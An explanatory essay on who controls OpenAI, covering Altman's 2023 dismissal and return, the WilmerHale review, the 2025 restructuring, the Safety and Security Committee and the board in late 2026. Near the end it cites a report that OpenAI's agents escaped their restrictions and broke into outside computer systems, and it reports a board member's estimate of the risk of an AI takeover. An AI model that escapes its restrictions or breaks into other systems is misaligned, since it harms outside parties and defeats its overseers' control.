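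Everyone here also had an interest to protect. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman, and Murati now runs a competing company. But Murati had worked to bring Altman back, and she said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. The directors also gave their explanation during the crisis, not only later in court. A memo that all four signed that weekend, which *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* quotes from The New York Times, blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency".

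EA may still have affected how much the alleged lying mattered to them. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes how Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, came to see Altman's evasions as a danger to humanity rather than just the usual manoeuvres of a Silicon Valley executive. If you think AGI could kill everyone, you have an extra reason to care whether the person building it tells the truth. Hao was writing about Amodei and OpenAI's safety-minded staff, but the same could well be true of Toner and McCauley. EA explains less about D'Angelo, who had the weakest ties to it and voted the same way.

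### "A bunch of effective altruists"

The ties may also have contributed to the crisis by worrying OpenAI's executives. The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the firing, executives in a Slack channel that included Sutskever were discussing their worry about "being painted in the press as 'a bunch of effective altruists'", and one senior executive wanted the company to "uplevel" its "independence". A participant in the forum discussion *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* quoted the words about the press and took the exchange to mean that executives had told Sutskever they wanted effective altruists off the board, which goes further than the words the newspaper quoted.

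Goldman's article, which raised the question about the directors and reported OpenAI's flat denial, had appeared about a day earlier, but the timing does not show that it prompted the discussion. The Journal described a concern that had grown over recent months, particularly after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and that centred partly on Toner, whose paper was already causing trouble. The denial also suggests that OpenAI was sensitive about the effective altruism label before Goldman published anything.

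If the EA label made Toner easier to push out, then her EA ties helped bring on the crisis, though not in the way Khosla meant. Altman's attempt to remove her became one of the directors' main examples of why they could no longer trust him.

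## Who controlled OpenAI after Altman returned

Formal control of a company is the legal right to make decisions, such as appointing directors or vetoing a sale. People have effective control over a decision if they can make it fail by refusing to go along with it. In most companies the same people have both, but in November 2023 OpenAI's directors found out over a weekend that they had only formal control.

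The investors' refusal to put in new money would have hurt OpenAI only over months. OpenAI might have survived losing Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, but it could not have survived losing nearly all its staff, so the employees' threat to quit made the dismissal fail. Without Microsoft's offer, though, many of them would have been threatening to quit with no job to go to.

The old directors still had bargaining power because nobody could replace them without their agreement, and the terms they accepted kept Altman and Brockman off the new board. The employees' veto was also limited. It reversed a decision that almost everyone at the company opposed, but it probably wouldn't work on a question that divided them.

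### The interim board and the WilmerHale review

Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November under the interim board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He wrote at the time that the company was still discussing how Sutskever could keep working there (Fortune, 2023).

Taylor and Summers oversaw a review of the firing, and on 8 December OpenAI (2023) announced that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

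WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to his firing. It also found that the directors' public statement gave their reasons accurately, and that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They also fired Altman in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. The firm concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

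That last finding clears Altman of less than it seems to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not require it. The finding about the public statement is also limited. If the directors gave their reasons accurately, they believed Altman had not been candid, but that does not establish whether they were right.

OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders could not see which of Altman's statements the directors had distrusted or what the witnesses said about them. Taylor and Summers also had an interest in the result, since they got their seats through the agreement that brought Altman back and were now recommending that the board endorse it. Still, the summary is not flattering to either side, and its account of a rushed process matches what Sutskever later said under oath.

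Altman rejoined the board when the review ended, along with three new members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The new members knew how large organisations work, but none specialised in AI safety. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

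### Goldman's "festering wound"

On 23 May 2024, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that OpenAI seemed "on the brink of a civil war", six months after its staff had acted "in lockstep" in November 2023.

Sutskever had just left, as had Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had led the Superalignment team with him. The team worked on ways to control AI systems more capable than people, and Leike said on resigning that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure the day before Goldman's article appeared and suggested that the company was sowing division among people who raised concerns. Goldman connected these exits with OpenAI's failure to give Superalignment the computing power it had promised, leaks revealing aggressive tactics against former employees, and the actor Scarlett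 Johansson's complaint that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers.

Goldman's evidence was mostly the departing employees' public statements, already published news, and comments from Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group. Newman saw "stress fractures" but still thought Altman was probably the steadiest person to run the company. Goldman wrote that Altman's direct involvement in the departures was "not clear", but that it was "difficult to imagine" that the tone he set had nothing to do with them. The second claim is a reasonable guess. She also suggested a more ordinary cause, a clash between researchers who had joined a noncommercial lab and the hundreds of product and sales people hired since ChatGPT.

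Only Sutskever is firmly linked to the board crisis, because he had voted to dismiss Altman. Leike complained about safety, which according to WilmerHale was not why the directors acted, and Johansson's complaint was unrelated to the crisis.

The departures show how limited the employees' power was. More than 700 people had threatened to leave at once and got what they wanted, but when people left one at a time in May, OpenAI carried on. Goldman pointed out that dozens of employees were still working on safety and asked whether they felt able to speak out.

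Toner and McCauley went further in The Economist a few days later. They had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could be a model for responsible companies, but had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments therefore had to regulate AI. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account of events, cited the WilmerHale review and said Altman had been forthcoming with them, though they agreed that governments should have a role.

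Their reply defends Altman better than it answers the argument, which does not depend on him. A board that cannot enforce a dismissal has the same problem even when the chief executive is honest. But one failure is weak evidence about a whole industry, and WilmerHale's findings suggest another explanation for it. The directors might have succeeded in removing Altman if they had investigated properly, warned Microsoft and published their reasons.

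### The structure since October 2025

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. In December 2024 the company proposed to run its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would have lost that control and kept only charitable projects.

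The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The two attorneys general intervened and made the original plan fail. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on that basis in October.

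The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the PBC, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation controls the PBC through special Class N shares, not its 26 per cent stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and let it remove them.

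Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or issue other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, but it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a material cut in those shares' rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan.

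The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the power most relevant to a dangerous model. It effectively has a right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a model's release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be a director of the PBC. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not the cost to shareholders.

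In 2023, four of the board's six votes were enough to dismiss Altman. If the Foundation's directors wanted to dismiss him again, the decision would ordinarily fall to the PBC's board, because the conditions do not let the Foundation dismiss the PBC's chief executive directly. If that board refused, the Foundation could replace its members with people who agreed. The formalities might be quick, since most directors sit on both boards, but employees could still threaten to leave.

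### Did the mission lose legal force?

Not For Private Gain (2025) put the critics' legal case to the two attorneys general in May 2025. Under the old operating agreement, the duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) by default need only balance the mission against profit. The coalition argued that letting the nonprofit choose the directors would not solve this, because directors have the same legal duty to balance whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice. Only significant shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC for neglecting its purpose, and the coalition knew of no reported case of one doing so.

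The attorneys general then required OpenAI to put the mission first on safety and security, which met part of this objection. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal. But the mission used to come first in every decision, and the PBC's directors may now weigh it against profit on other matters, such as lobbying. So the critics are right that the mission lost legal force, though it lost the least on safety and security, where a mistake could be most dangerous.

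The coalition also doubted that the Foundation would use the powers it had kept. Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the PBC, but they have different duties on each. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. The committee's powers are partly defined in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published.

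Another of its objections, to shareholders' power to remove PBC directors, looks weaker once one does the arithmetic. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its original 26 per cent against a removal, the removal would need about 67 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or nine-tenths of everyone else's shares. Microsoft could block it by siding with the Foundation, and even if a removal succeeded, the Foundation would name the replacements. The protection shrinks as new shares dilute the Foundation's stake. At 15 per cent, a removal would need a little under four-fifths of the other shares.

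OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), addressed to California's attorney general, accused a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. On its website, OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit has always controlled the business, that ordinary shares help it raise the money the mission needs, and that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance". The last point has some force, since two hostile boards could paralyse a company. But boards that share directors will probably have little of the friction that the critics want.

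The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. OpenAI could answer that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

### The board in late 2026

By November 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors: Taylor (still chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, and Paul Christiano.

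Christiano joined in September 2026. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he is a member of the Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he has recused himself from anything that concerns OpenAI.

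Christiano's appointment seems to meet Delaware's condition that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, should have no seat on the PBC's board. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means serving in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the longer-serving directors would have had to leave the PBC's board.

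Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His main worry was that AI systems would soon take over AI research and improve very quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that in November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent and said of the laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

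The committee may not be able to give Christiano that. It oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, but the strongest measure the attorneys general spelled out is halting a release, and the research that alarms him happens before any release. He is also one of several members, and the public has little to judge the committee by. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, noted that Kolter had made no public comment on recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems. California's attorney general has been more visible, serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

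Elon Musk tried to change who controlled OpenAI by suing for Altman's removal and an end to the for-profit conversion. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) explained that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The new structure therefore stayed in place without a court having approved it. Musk said he would appeal.

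Three weeks later OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) described the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit". In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety and alignment, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) gave the new date. A listing would not in itself transfer formal control, because Class N shareholders would still choose the directors. But it would probably dilute the Foundation's 26 per cent stake, and investors could put daily pressure on the board through a falling share price, which they could not do in 2023.
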